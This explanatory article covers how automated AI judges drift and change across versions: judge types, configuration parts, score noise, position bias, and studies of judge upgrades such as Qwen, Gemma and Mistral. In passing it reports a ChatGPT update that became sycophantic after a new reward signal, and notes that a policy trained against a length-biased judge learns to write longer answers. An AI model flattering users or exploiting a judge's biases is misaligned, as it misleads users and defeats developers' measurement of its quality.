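# Drift and versioning of automated judges in AI training and release

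## What is an automated judge, and what can change in it?

An automated judge is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of another AI model. Developers use judges because training and testing language models require far more grading than people can do by hand. The scores influence which behaviours training reinforces and which models a company approves for release. Changes to a judge's underlying model, instructions or settings can therefore unintentionally change decisions about training and release.

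### Kinds of judge and kinds of verdict

Suppose an online shop runs a support chatbot, and a customer asks whether she can return headphones after opening the box. The chatbot answers that she has 30 days and can print a return label from her account, but it doesn't mention that she will need her order number. A prompted language model, a reward model or a classifier could grade this answer.

A general-purpose language model can act as a judge if a developer gives it a prompt containing the answer and a rubric, the written criteria for judging it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of language-model training, reproduces an influential prompt of this kind from MT-Bench, a test of chat ability. The judge must compare two answers for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, ignore their length and order, and finish with a letter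 for the winner or for a tie. Developers now often write a separate rubric for each question. Lambert's example, for a request about museum exhibits, has five hard rules, such as naming exactly five artifacts, and five looser principles, such as clear organisation. Some rubrics also weight each criterion, with negative weights for common mistakes. Using a rubric for the headphones question, a judge might give 4 out of 5, taking off a point for the missing order number.

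A reward model works without written criteria. Developers train it on preference data, records of which answers people (or another judge) preferred, until it tends to give preferred answers higher scores. Its score for the headphones answer, say 1.3, has no fixed scale and is meaningful only when compared with its scores for other answers to the same question.

A classifier sorts outputs into categories. OpenAI offers one that checks text and images for harmful content. It returns a yes-or-no flag and, for each category of harm, a confidence score between 0 and 1. The headphones answer would presumably score near zero in every category, whether or not it helped the customer.

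Judges also differ in the form of their verdict. Some rate a single output, and others choose between two. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes choosing between two as the dominant form for judges built on language models. Such a verdict also depends on the competing answer. The headphones answer could beat a curt "yes" and lose to a reply that mentions the order number, even if neither the answer nor the judge changes.

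### Where judges sit between training and users

The earliest stage that uses an automated judge is the labelling of preference data. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model reads two answers and picks the one that better fits a written principle, and these picks are used in place of human preferences. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from models have little noise but more bias. If that is right, replacing the labelling judge swaps one set of systematic errors for another, and any reward model trained on the labels can learn the new errors.

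In reinforcement learning, the judge's scores directly shape the model being trained, which is called the policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the judge gives each answer a score, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats with the updated policy, often for thousands of batches or more. Many set-ups add a penalty for differing too much from a frozen copy of the starting model. Nothing in the loop compares the scores with what the developer wanted, so if the judge gives extra points for length, the policy's answers will tend to get longer.

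Training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved at different moments, and a team can use a judge to pick the best one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty ChatGPT update, describes a related kind of selection, in which the company tests many small changes to training separately, combines them in one model and evaluates that model for launch. OpenAI does not say how much of this testing automated judges do.

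A release gate is a rule that lets a model ship only if its scores pass a set bar. At the time of that update, OpenAI let safety evaluations block a launch, and these dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. It used its measures of hallucination (the invention of false facts) and deception more to track progress. A small difference between judges can decide whether a model passes a gate. If the shop requires an average of 3.5, a new chatbot that scores 3.6 ships, but with a judge that marks 0.2 lower it would score 3.4 and fail.

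After release, judges monitor live traffic. In the usual arrangement, which Li (2026) describes in *Who Drifted*, a judge scores each conversation, a dashboard shows the running average, and the engineers on duty get an alert when the average falls. To save money, a team can run a cheap judge on every conversation and a stronger one on a sample. At the prices Li used, a call to the cheap judge cost an eighth as much as a call to the stronger one.

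A gate or dashboard judge can only accept, reject or raise an alarm about a model that already exists. A judge that supplies labels or rewards helps to make the model, so a change in the judge can affect the model even after the team restores the old judge.

### The parts of a judge version

A judge version is everything that determines a judge's scores, plus the thresholds that turn those scores into decisions. Any of these parts can change during ordinary work.

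| Part | What it does | An everyday change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the judge model responds to any text | A provider moves a model name to a newer release |
| Prompt | Gives the judge its instructions and the material to grade | An engineer adds two worked examples |
| Rubric | Lists the criteria | A policy team rewords "polite" as "warm and polite" |
| Sampling settings | Control the randomness of the judge's text and how long it reasons | A manager lowers the reasoning effort to cut costs |
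| Score parser | Extracts the score from the judge's text | A new parser accepts "4" but not "4/5" |
| Threshold | Turns a score into pass or fail | A release manager raises the bar from 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Weights of combined signals | Set each score's share in a total | A team adds customer ratings to the sum |

OpenAI's *Graders*, the guide to a service the company is now retiring, describes a single short configuration file that names the judge model, contains the prompt and rubric, and sets the sampling options, score range and pass mark. Another type of file combines several judges with a formula, such as the average of two scores. Customers could use graders to test and train models.

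A judge's weights can change without any action by the team that uses it. Providers therefore offer snapshots, which are releases they promise not to alter, usually with a date in the name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that for some older models, a short name without a date points to the most recent snapshot, so the model behind the name can change. For newer models, the name without a date is itself a fixed snapshot. OpenAI intends to keep upgrading the model behind its harmful-content classifier, and warns customers that rules built on the classifier's scores may need recalibration.

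Even a judge pinned to a snapshot can change. Anthropic states that the request routing, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change while its weights stay the same, and that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. Customers cannot pin these components in a configuration file. Snapshots also expire, so pinning a judge to one only delays its replacement. OpenAI will shut down its o3 snapshot on December 11, 2026 and its GPT-4.1 snapshot on January 14, 2027. Its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but the company announced the GPT-4.1 date only three months ahead.

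Changing one part of a judge's version can also change another. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and many teams set it to 0 for judges. Letta's evaluation software automatically changes the temperature to 1.0 when the judge is one of certain OpenAI reasoning models. A team that switches to one of these models may therefore change the temperature too without realizing it.

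The parser is easy to overlook because it contains no AI. OpenAI's service counts any reply from the judge that is not a number as 0, the same score as a worthless answer. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. Debate appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 0.317 on a scale from 0 to 1. But their software recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not parse a first-round verdict, and it kept no log of how often that happened, so they concluded that they could not credit the gain to the debate.

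*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a 2026 workshop paper, includes a case in which ChatGPT graded the same eight saved outputs under three judge versions. The average scores were 0, 8 and 10 out of 10. Eight outputs are far too few to show how much a change of version typically moves scores, but they do show that it can move the average from one end of the scale to the other.

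Adding a new reward signal can reduce the influence of an existing one, even if the existing signal's scores don't change. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

### Four causes of a moved score

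The shop's monthly report shows a score of 4 for the headphones question in March and 3 in June. The chatbot, the judge or the question itself may have changed, or the difference may be due to chance.

The chatbot itself may have changed. Given the same question in June, it might now leave out the 30-day limit as well as the order number, and a 3 would then be fair. This can happen without any change to the chatbot's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces complaints about the company's programming assistant to three changes outside the model itself. Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep replies short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm from that instruction, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop on one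 evaluation.

Judge drift is a change over time in the score a judge gives to the same output. For example, a judge might give a chatbot's answer a 3 in June, two points lower than it gave the identical answer in March, because someone added "tells the customer everything she needs" to the rubric and the answer leaves out the order number. This counts as drift even if the new score is better, because the March and June scores don't measure the same thing. Drift doesn't always move every score equally. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) distinguishes a shift of all scores together from a reordering of outputs and from a collapse of nearly all scores onto one value.

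The third possibility is that the June line concerns another customer, who opened the box and lost the charger. Anyone can check this for a single answer by reading the chat, but such a change can't be seen in an average. Suppose easy questions about returns score 4.2 on average and hard ones 2.2. If nine in ten questions are easy in March but only four in ten are in June, the average falls from 4.0 to 3.0, even though the chatbot handles each type of question as well as before and the judge marks the same way. The set of graded replies can also change inside the grading software, for instance when a new parser drops replies that the old one could read. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend that every report state how many items were valid, how many the parser could read, and how ties were handled.

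A score can also change by chance, because a judge can give different scores to the same text on different runs. If this judge gives the headphones answer a 4 in seven runs out of ten and a 3 in the other three, then one grading in March and one in June will show a fall from 4 to 3 about a fifth of the time (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). Larger samples make such false drops rarer, but frequent checking gives them more chances to appear. Li simulated streams of scores in which nothing had changed and repeated a standard significance test each time a new score arrived, as teams commonly do. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams.

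More than one cause can act in the same month, and their effects can cancel out. If an update improves the chatbot while a new judge marks more strictly, the report may show a 4 again in June, and nobody will investigate. A steady score is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. When the score falls, what the shop should do next depends on the cause. Li points to the two expensive mistakes: withdrawing a good product because the judge changed, and keeping a worse one because the team blamed the judge.

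## How consistent is a judge that has not been changed?

A team looking for judge drift needs to know how much an unchanged judge's scores vary by chance, because a change smaller than that isn't evidence of drift. In recent experiments, some judges almost never changed a verdict when re-run, while others changed about one in ten.

### Why the same answers get different verdicts

The most familiar cause of inconsistency is randomness in the judge's choice of words, which can change its reasoning and sometimes its verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare pairs of answers to 29 questions, 50 times per pair, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. Some pairs got the same verdict all 50 times, but for more than a quarter of pairs, over 20% of verdicts differed from the majority. Yagubyan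 chose answers of similar quality, which makes disagreement more likely. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, which may account for part of the 13.6%.

In Yagubyan's experiment, setting the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick the most likely word, cut the dissent to 2.8% for one judge and 7.9% for the other. Many teams expect identical results at this setting. The remaining dissent probably comes from the way providers run their models. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can change the last digits of the sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that this tiny difference can decide which word the model picks when two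 are nearly tied. The text after that word may then differ too. *Instability Floors* (2026), which tested medical AI agents rather than judges, found that three of four models run locally became fully consistent at temperature 0, but a model hosted by a provider did not. Software exists that removes the batch effect, but it makes models somewhat slower.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured how much variation remains in newer judges. Four judges, each fixed to one version at temperature 0, graded the same saved answers from ten models in each of ten runs. On a test of 805 questions, two runs disagreed on 0.24% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5, 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's verdict varied across the ten runs on 13.5% of comparisons, many of them presumably close calls.

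Differences between runs of an unchanged judge often average out over a whole test. With Gemini as the judge, the top five models were the same in all ten runs. But with Sonnet as the judge on another test, the top three differed in at least half of the pairs of runs. Zhang and Yang also measured this noise before attributing changes in the order of outputs to a new judge version. The rank correlation between two runs of an unchanged judge was 0.68 to 0.82 for most of their judges (1 would mean an identical order), and only 0.34 for an older Mistral model.

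The order of the two answers can also decide a verdict, since some judges favour the first answer and others the second. The format of the reply can affect the verdict too. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, about 24% of Gemini's replies contained no readable verdict because they hit the length limit first. Ayyagari had given the model an unusually small reasoning budget, which probably contributed. Requiring a separate field for the verdict almost eliminated the problem.

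Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect which answer a judge prefers. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases. Chance may explain some of those changes, since each prompt was run only 20 times per case.

### Measuring consistency

Suppose the online shop asks a judge to compare its old and new chatbots' replies to ten questions. The judge sees the old chatbot's reply first in runs 1 and 2, and the new chatbot's reply first in run 3. A member of staff also picks the better reply for each question.

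| Question | Staff | Run 1 | Run 2 | Order swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | old | old | old | old |
| 2 | old | old | old | old |
| 3 | old | old | old | new |
| 4 | old | old | old | old |
| 5 | old | old | old | old |
| 6 | new | old | old | new |
| 7 | new | old | old | new |
| 8 | new | new | new | new |
| 9 | new | new | new | new |
| 10 | new | old | new | new |

Test–retest agreement is the share of items on which an unchanged judge gives the same result in two runs. Runs 1 and 2 differ only on question 10, so their agreement is 90%.

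The position-flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes when the two answers swap places. Between run 1 and the swapped run, the verdict changed on questions 3, 6, 7 and 10, a rate of 40%. The verdict on question 10 also changed without a swap, so its flip may be ordinary noise.

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Run 1 matches the member of staff on seven of the ten questions, or 0.7. Run 1 picks the old chatbot 80% of the time and the member of staff picks it 50%. Two raters choosing at random at those rates would agree on half the questions on average (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5). Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that agreement could exceed chance, which gives (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

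Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, applied measures of this kind to 21 judges from nine companies. They collected about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0 in March and April 2026. For 17 of the judges, they repeated each comparison three to five times and swapped the order. Test–retest reliability, corrected for chance, averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench, a harder test in which one answer is objectively correct. The position-flip rate averaged 10% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, where it ranged from 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 38% for GPT-4o-mini.

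The judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to this correction, but that is probably only part of the explanation. If chance agreement were one third, as they state, 85% agreement would give a kappa of nearly 0.8. Ties may explain some of the rest, because the percentages leave out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappas seem to include them, and judges may do badly on ties. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the second-lowest on JudgeBench, so a team can't assume that a published figure will hold for its own outputs.

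### Separating the judge from the outputs

Agreement figures reflect both the judge's behaviour and the difficulty of the material. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tried to separate the two with a method from educational testing. Item response theory uses many students' exam answers to estimate both the students' ability and the difficulty of the questions. Here the outputs take the place of the students, and slightly different versions of the judge's prompt replace the questions.

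Each output has a hidden quality, θ, which is the same under every version of the prompt. Each version has a threshold, β, for each score: the quality at which an output has an even chance of getting at least that score. Each version also has a discrimination, α, which sets how sharply the chance rises with quality. The chance that an output gets at least score k is:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β_k)))

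If an output has a quality of 0.5, the prompt has a discrimination of 2, and the threshold for a 4 is at 0, the output has a 73% chance of getting at least a 4. If a typo in the prompt moves the threshold to 1, the same output's chance falls to 27%.

Choi and colleagues gave seven judges an original prompt and three variants with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. They applied two checks to each judge on each criterion, such as fluency or relevance. First, outputs with the same score should have a similar spread of hidden quality under every variant, within about 10%. Second, at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality should reflect real differences rather than uncertainty in the estimates. No judge passed both checks on all 20 criteria, and GPT-4o passed both on six. The result of the 70% check depends partly on the outputs being judged, because real differences are small when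 the outputs are all about equally good.

### Consistent judges can be wrong

A judge that always picked the first answer would have perfect test–retest agreement but be useless. Norman and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in Qwen 3 8B. It had the highest test–retest reliability in their study, 0.99 on MT-Bench, but swapping the order of the answers changed 19% of its verdicts there and 37% on JudgeBench, where its kappa was only 0.29. Choi and colleagues found that judges of AI-generated images passed the 70% check, at 80% to 96%, even though their scores barely correlated with human ratings.

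A judge can also make a repeatable error by preferring longer answers regardless of quality. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but they used a single rubric. Ayyagari's results suggest that the problem persists. Three judges preferred the answers of Qwen3-235B to those of Claude Opus 4.5, which were 43% shorter. When Ayyagari counted only answers close in length to a fixed reference answer, two of the three preferred Opus.

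### Repeated runs at MagicSchool

A team can reduce random error by running a judge several times. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, did this as part of an overhaul of 21 judges. Each judge looks for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or excessive praise, and staff read the replies that it flags. Most flags seemed to be false alarms. A second model re-examined 140,000 flags and did not confirm 94% of them. Once, a vendor upgraded a judge's underlying model, and the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to establish that the replies had not become worse.

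MagicSchool gave 16 of the judges a panel, chose the underlying model separately for each judge, and softened many of the rubrics. A panel is three to five runs of the same model with the same rubric, and it flags a reply only if every run fails it. It stops at the first pass, so most replies need only about one run. The old rubric for excessive praise could fail a reply for three praising phrases. The new one requires at least five, which must crowd out the educational content and be obvious on a careful first reading.

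On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the judges raised 88 flags, down from 4,002. Of these, 43 were real failures, up from 24, so the share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%. On a separate set of 570 blatant failures, every judge caught all of its cases, whereas the weakest had previously caught 73%.

MagicSchool chose the new settings using the same 2,482 cases, so precision on fresh cases may be lower. The results on blatant failures are also weak evidence about subtle ones, which a unanimity rule is most likely to miss. If a single run catches a subtle failure 80% of the time, and the runs are independent, a panel of five that must all agree catches it only 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

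The company's records suggest that the rubric edits contributed more to the improvement than the panels did. In an early test on three judges, using three runs instead of one, with the rubrics unchanged, cut flags by only about 40%. The other 60% appeared in all three runs, and since nearly all the original flags in the study were false, most of these were probably repeated mistakes. If errors were independent, a judge that wrongly failed a good reply one time in ten would do so three times in a row only one time in a thousand.

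Repeated runs can't remove an error that comes from the model or the rubric, because every run shares it. After the overhaul, MagicSchool's judge for incomplete replies still flagged 20 cases, each by a unanimous vote of five runs. Staff found that all 20 flags were false. (A table caption in the paper calls them correct, but that would bring the number of correct flags to at least 50, more than the 43 it reports in total.)

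Using different models doesn't necessarily help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases that a judge called Jev had got wrong with high confidence. The median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer in all 83. Some of the reference answers may have been wrong, but a panel's verdicts can't be used to identify which ones if its members all agree.

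### How large a difference must be

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest difference between two average scores that random error alone would rarely produce. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, and each average covers n items, the formula becomes 1.96 × σ × √(2/n). The difference shrinks as n grows because random errors partly cancel in an average.

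For Yagubyan's two judges, σ was about 0.6 on a 10-point scale. If such a judge scores the same 100 saved outputs in March and June, the smallest meaningful difference between the two average scores is 1.96 × 0.6 × √(2/100), or about 0.17 points. If the judge had not changed, the averages would differ by less than that about 95% of the time. For a single output, the smallest meaningful difference is about 1.7 points.

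A comparison of two chatbots needs a larger difference, because the result also depends on which questions are used. The new chatbot might be better at questions about returns and worse at questions about deliveries. If this adds variation with a standard deviation of 0.8, σ becomes √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0.

| Number of items | Same outputs scored twice | Two chatbots compared |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
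| 100 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Published rankings often depend on differences too small to interpret. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, found that its judge's random variation was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models. Ayyagari used Gemini to rank ten models on 500 questions, and six of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close to separate. Removing the judge's random variation would not have reduced that number, because the main limit was the number of questions.

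More questions do not help, however, if the judge has a lasting preference for one system. If it always gives one chatbot half a point too much, the error will still be half a point after 10,000 questions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* concludes that only adding judges that do not share the preference can reduce this kind of error.

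## What happens to scores when the judge model is replaced by a newer one?

When a provider releases a newer model, teams often switch their judge to it and keep the same prompt, rubric and pass mark. In experiments so far, some newer judges have been stricter and others more lenient, although many teams expect them to be stricter. One newer judge ranked the outputs in a noticeably different order, and another gave almost every output the same score.

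### Three kinds of change

Zhang and Yang explain these outcomes with a simple model of a judge. The judge rates an output on several criteria, multiplies each rating by a weight, adds up the results together with a fixed offset, and converts the total into a score:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

The z's are the ratings on each criterion, the w's are the weights, and b is the offset. The function g converts the total into a score, which always rises with the total. Nobody can observe these quantities directly, but the model helps explain which changes a team can undo.

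Suppose the online shop's old judge rates three replies, giving accuracy three quarters of the weight and warmth one quarter. The last three columns show what three different replacements might do.

| Reply | Accuracy | Warmth | Old judge | New judge adds 0.5 | New judge weights both equally | New judge gives nearly everything a 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4 |
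| B | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |

Adding 0.5 to everything is an origin change: the scores move together and the order stays the same. The shop can repair it by raising its pass mark by 0.5. More generally, rescaling works whenever the new judge keeps the weights in the same proportion, even if it also stretches the scale. If each new weight is c times the old one, the shop can work back from an old score to the weighted total, and then forward to the new score:

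new score = g_new(c × (g_old⁻¹(old score) − b_old) + b_new)

Weighting both criteria equally changes the order of the replies. Reply A used to beat reply C by half a point and now loses to it by a full point. No rescaling can fix this, because A and B both scored 4.0 under the old judge but score 3.0 and 4.0 under the new one. A conversion rule would have to turn the same old score into two different new ones.

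This problem doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Reply A scores one point higher than B for accuracy and three points lower for warmth. These differences cancel out under the old weights but not under the new ones. Such trade-offs exist whenever the proportions of the weights change, and Zhang and Yang prove that some outputs must then swap places in the ranking, as long as the outputs are varied enough.

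The last column shows resolution loss. Every score is a 4, so the scores no longer show which reply is better, and rescaling them would only change every 4 to the same other number.

### Three upgrades of open-weight judges

Zhang and Yang tested three upgrades: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. Anyone can download these models, so they could be sure that each version's weights stayed fixed. The judges scored 348 research proposals adapted from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers' scores were available. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study, fixing their main analyses before they saw the judges' scores.

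The anchor set consists of 48 proposals set aside from the rest, including 12 sound ones and 12 with known flaws. Score shifts are reported in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores are spread.

Qwen 3.6 scored proposals higher than Qwen 3.5 did, by 0.31 standard deviations on the anchor set and 0.33 on 220 other proposals. Scores rose for weak, middling and strong proposals alike, so the change was mainly a shift in the scale's origin. The increase may have been partly a correction, because Qwen 3.5 had marked sound proposals too low. Qwen 3.6 also separated sound proposals from flawed ones more clearly.

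Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchor set. On the other proposals it was only 0.11 stricter, a difference that could be due to chance. That average was small because large shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, but 0.20 more lenient on the middle third and 0.43 more lenient on the top third.

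This reversal, which Zhang and Yang treat as the clearest sign of an order change, isn't conclusive by itself. A judge that kept the same order but used more of the scale would also score weak proposals lower and strong ones higher, and rescaling could correct that. Two other results are stronger evidence of an order change. The best linear conversion from old scores to new ones reduced the spread of the differences between the two versions by less than 8%. And when the researchers ran both versions again, the differences for individual proposals were largely the same, with a correlation of 0.81.

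The best conversion did little better for Qwen, but Qwen's differences were mostly noise, with a correlation of only 0.25 between runs. A conversion fitted to 40 randomly chosen proposals typically removed about three quarters of Qwen's average shift. A team could therefore correct Qwen's average by rescaling, but not its scores for individual proposals.

A change in ranking can be an improvement. Of the six judges in the experiment, Gemma 4 agreed most closely with the human reviewers about which proposals were sound. Its rank correlation with their scores was 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the others.

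After the upgrade to version 3.2, the Mistral judge gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. Its average score was 0.45 standard deviations higher than the previous version's, so a team that checked only the average would have missed this failure and concluded that the new judge was slightly more lenient.

The new Mistral model could still process the proposals, since it wrote comments specific to each one, and the software had no trouble extracting its scores. When Zhang and Yang prompted it only to list defects, it listed slightly more for flawed proposals than for sound ones, which the old version had failed to do. The problem arose when the model had to turn its assessment into a number. Changing the temperature did not help, but rewording the prompt restored part of the lost spread in scores.

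### How much of the change was noise?

Many teams use a judge to pick the best outputs, so Zhang and Yang also measured how much of the top 30% changed with each upgrade. They ran every version twice on the same proposals to see how much of that change was noise.

| Share of the top 30% that changed | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version to new version | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Two runs of the old version | 24% | 24% | 38% |
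| Two runs of the new version | 29% | 11% | 3% |
| Reported change beyond the average of the two reruns | 12 points | 35 points | 14 points |

Of the 220 proposals, 66 were in Qwen's top 30%. Upgrading Qwen replaced about 24 of these, but running the same version twice would have replaced about 17. Most of the upgrade's apparent effect on the selection was therefore ordinary variation between runs.

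The figures for Gemma and Mistral are inconsistent. Adding the bottom row to the average of the two reruns gives 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral, but the top row has 39% and 59%. The Gemma upgrade changed far more than noise would, by either figure. The Mistral figure is hard to interpret because the new version gave equal scores to 86% of pairs of proposals, so its top 30% depended largely on the tie-breaking rule. That rule also explains why two runs of the new version agreed so well.

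Comparing the order of all the proposals, rather than only the top 30%, gives more consistent results. The rank correlation between old and new versions was 0.61 for Qwen, 0.51 for Gemma and 0.18 for Mistral. Each was lower than the correlation between two runs of the same version, whether old or new, though only slightly for Qwen.

### Did the newer models simply know more?

A newer model might score a proposal differently because it knows more about the subject, or because it saw the finished paper in training. The second was a real possibility in Zhang and Yang's study, where Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals they asked it about, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5.

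If a difference in knowledge caused the gap between versions, giving both versions the same facts should close it. Zhang and Yang had a model from another family write roughly six factual statements about each proposal, such as which algorithm it would modify and which datasets it would use. Both versions of Qwen and of Gemma then scored 128 proposals in total with these facts attached. As a control, the researchers tried general statements about the field that contained no information about the proposal, such as a definition of reinforcement learning.

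The real facts narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and the data rule out an effect of 0.14 or more. The irrelevant statements narrowed it by more, between 0.11 and 0.17. Any effect the facts had therefore seems to come from attaching a list of statements to the proposal, whatever the list contains. Most of the gap remained because the two versions responded differently to the same information.

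The experiment doesn't rule out every explanation based on knowledge. The researchers deliberately kept evaluative statements out of the lists, which covered only about 5% of the weaknesses that human reviewers found. They also tried short descriptions of a proposal's defects, which covered 29%. The descriptions narrowed the gap for Qwen but hardly at all for Gemma, and a preregistered repeat with Mistral found no effect. Nobody has yet tried evidence written by experts.

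The judges' written explanations suggest that the versions also differed in what they detected. Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the old and new explanations for each proposal. Where the score had moved by at least one point, the two explanations made substantially the same assessment in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. Otherwise, the new version usually cited different defects. No person checked these comparisons. If the comparisons are right, the simple model above is too optimistic, because it assumes that both versions give an output the same ratings on each criterion and differ only in how they combine those ratings.

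### The same upgrade on computer code

The effect of an upgrade also depends on what the judge is scoring. Zhang and Yang repeated the test on 48 short computer programs, half of which contained a deliberate bug.

| Upgrade | Research proposals | Computer code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | No clear shift |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear average shift, but a different order | No clear average shift |
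| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of scores identical | 0.79 more lenient, with no collapse |

On code, the new Mistral model gave its most common score only 31% of the time and distinguished correct programs from faulty ones almost as well as its predecessor. A team that tested the upgrade only on code would have had no warning of what would happen on proposals. This test was small and used a single rubric, and the researchers did not measure how much the scores on code vary between runs.

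Three upgrades are enough to show that newer judges aren't always stricter, but far too few to show how often each kind of change occurs. The same researchers later found GPT-5.5 stricter than GPT-5.4, but that result doesn't establish how often such changes occur either.

Switching to a different company's model may disrupt scores even more. Zhang and Yang compared the scores from their six judges across the three families, as if a team had replaced one judge with another. Between 40% and 77% of the top 30% changed, and the average score moved by as much as 1.6 standard deviations. They did not preregister this comparison.

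### Are newer judges more accurate?

A team might accept a change in its scores if newer judges were reliably better. Yang and colleagues tested whether they are, using sets of answer pairs in which people had already chosen the better answer. They compared four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases from MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7.

Eighteen tests each compared one judge with the next in its series on one dataset. After correction for the number of tests, only two showed a reliable gain, and both involved replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next one in the series. This raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a test with deliberately misleading answers. It also improved accuracy on a sample from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. On another dataset, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was no more accurate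 than the smallest (77% against 78%). No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

A new judge can change many verdicts without being more accurate overall. The test that Yang and colleagues used compares the number of verdicts that only the new judge got right with the number that only the old judge got right. If the new judge corrected 40 errors and made 40 new ones, the test would find no difference, even though 80 verdicts had changed.

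Bias didn't fall steadily with newer releases either. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, MiniMax M2.7 changed its verdict on 14.7% of LLMBar comparisons, the highest rate of the four releases. The smallest Qwen3 model did much worse than all four, changing its verdict on 32%.

These judges are weaker than the best models of 2026, but stronger models have also struggled with some kinds of judging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for human experts. The other models scored as low as about 41%, and all their scores were within the range that guessing could produce. They included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models at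 other tasks.

With only 92 pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models or show a trend between releases. The comparison with people also needs care, because Baig and colleagues let the researchers discuss their ratings in pairs, while the models had no such discussion. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Afterwards, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a clear difference between the two proposals.

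Some of Fable 5's errors were systematic. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and models tended to favour the one that answered it more directly, against the rubric's instructions. When Baig and colleagues removed the question from the prompt, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

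Accuracy depended on settings as well as the choice of model. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, so a team that upgraded to Fable 5 but lowered the effort to save money might lose the benefit of the upgrade.

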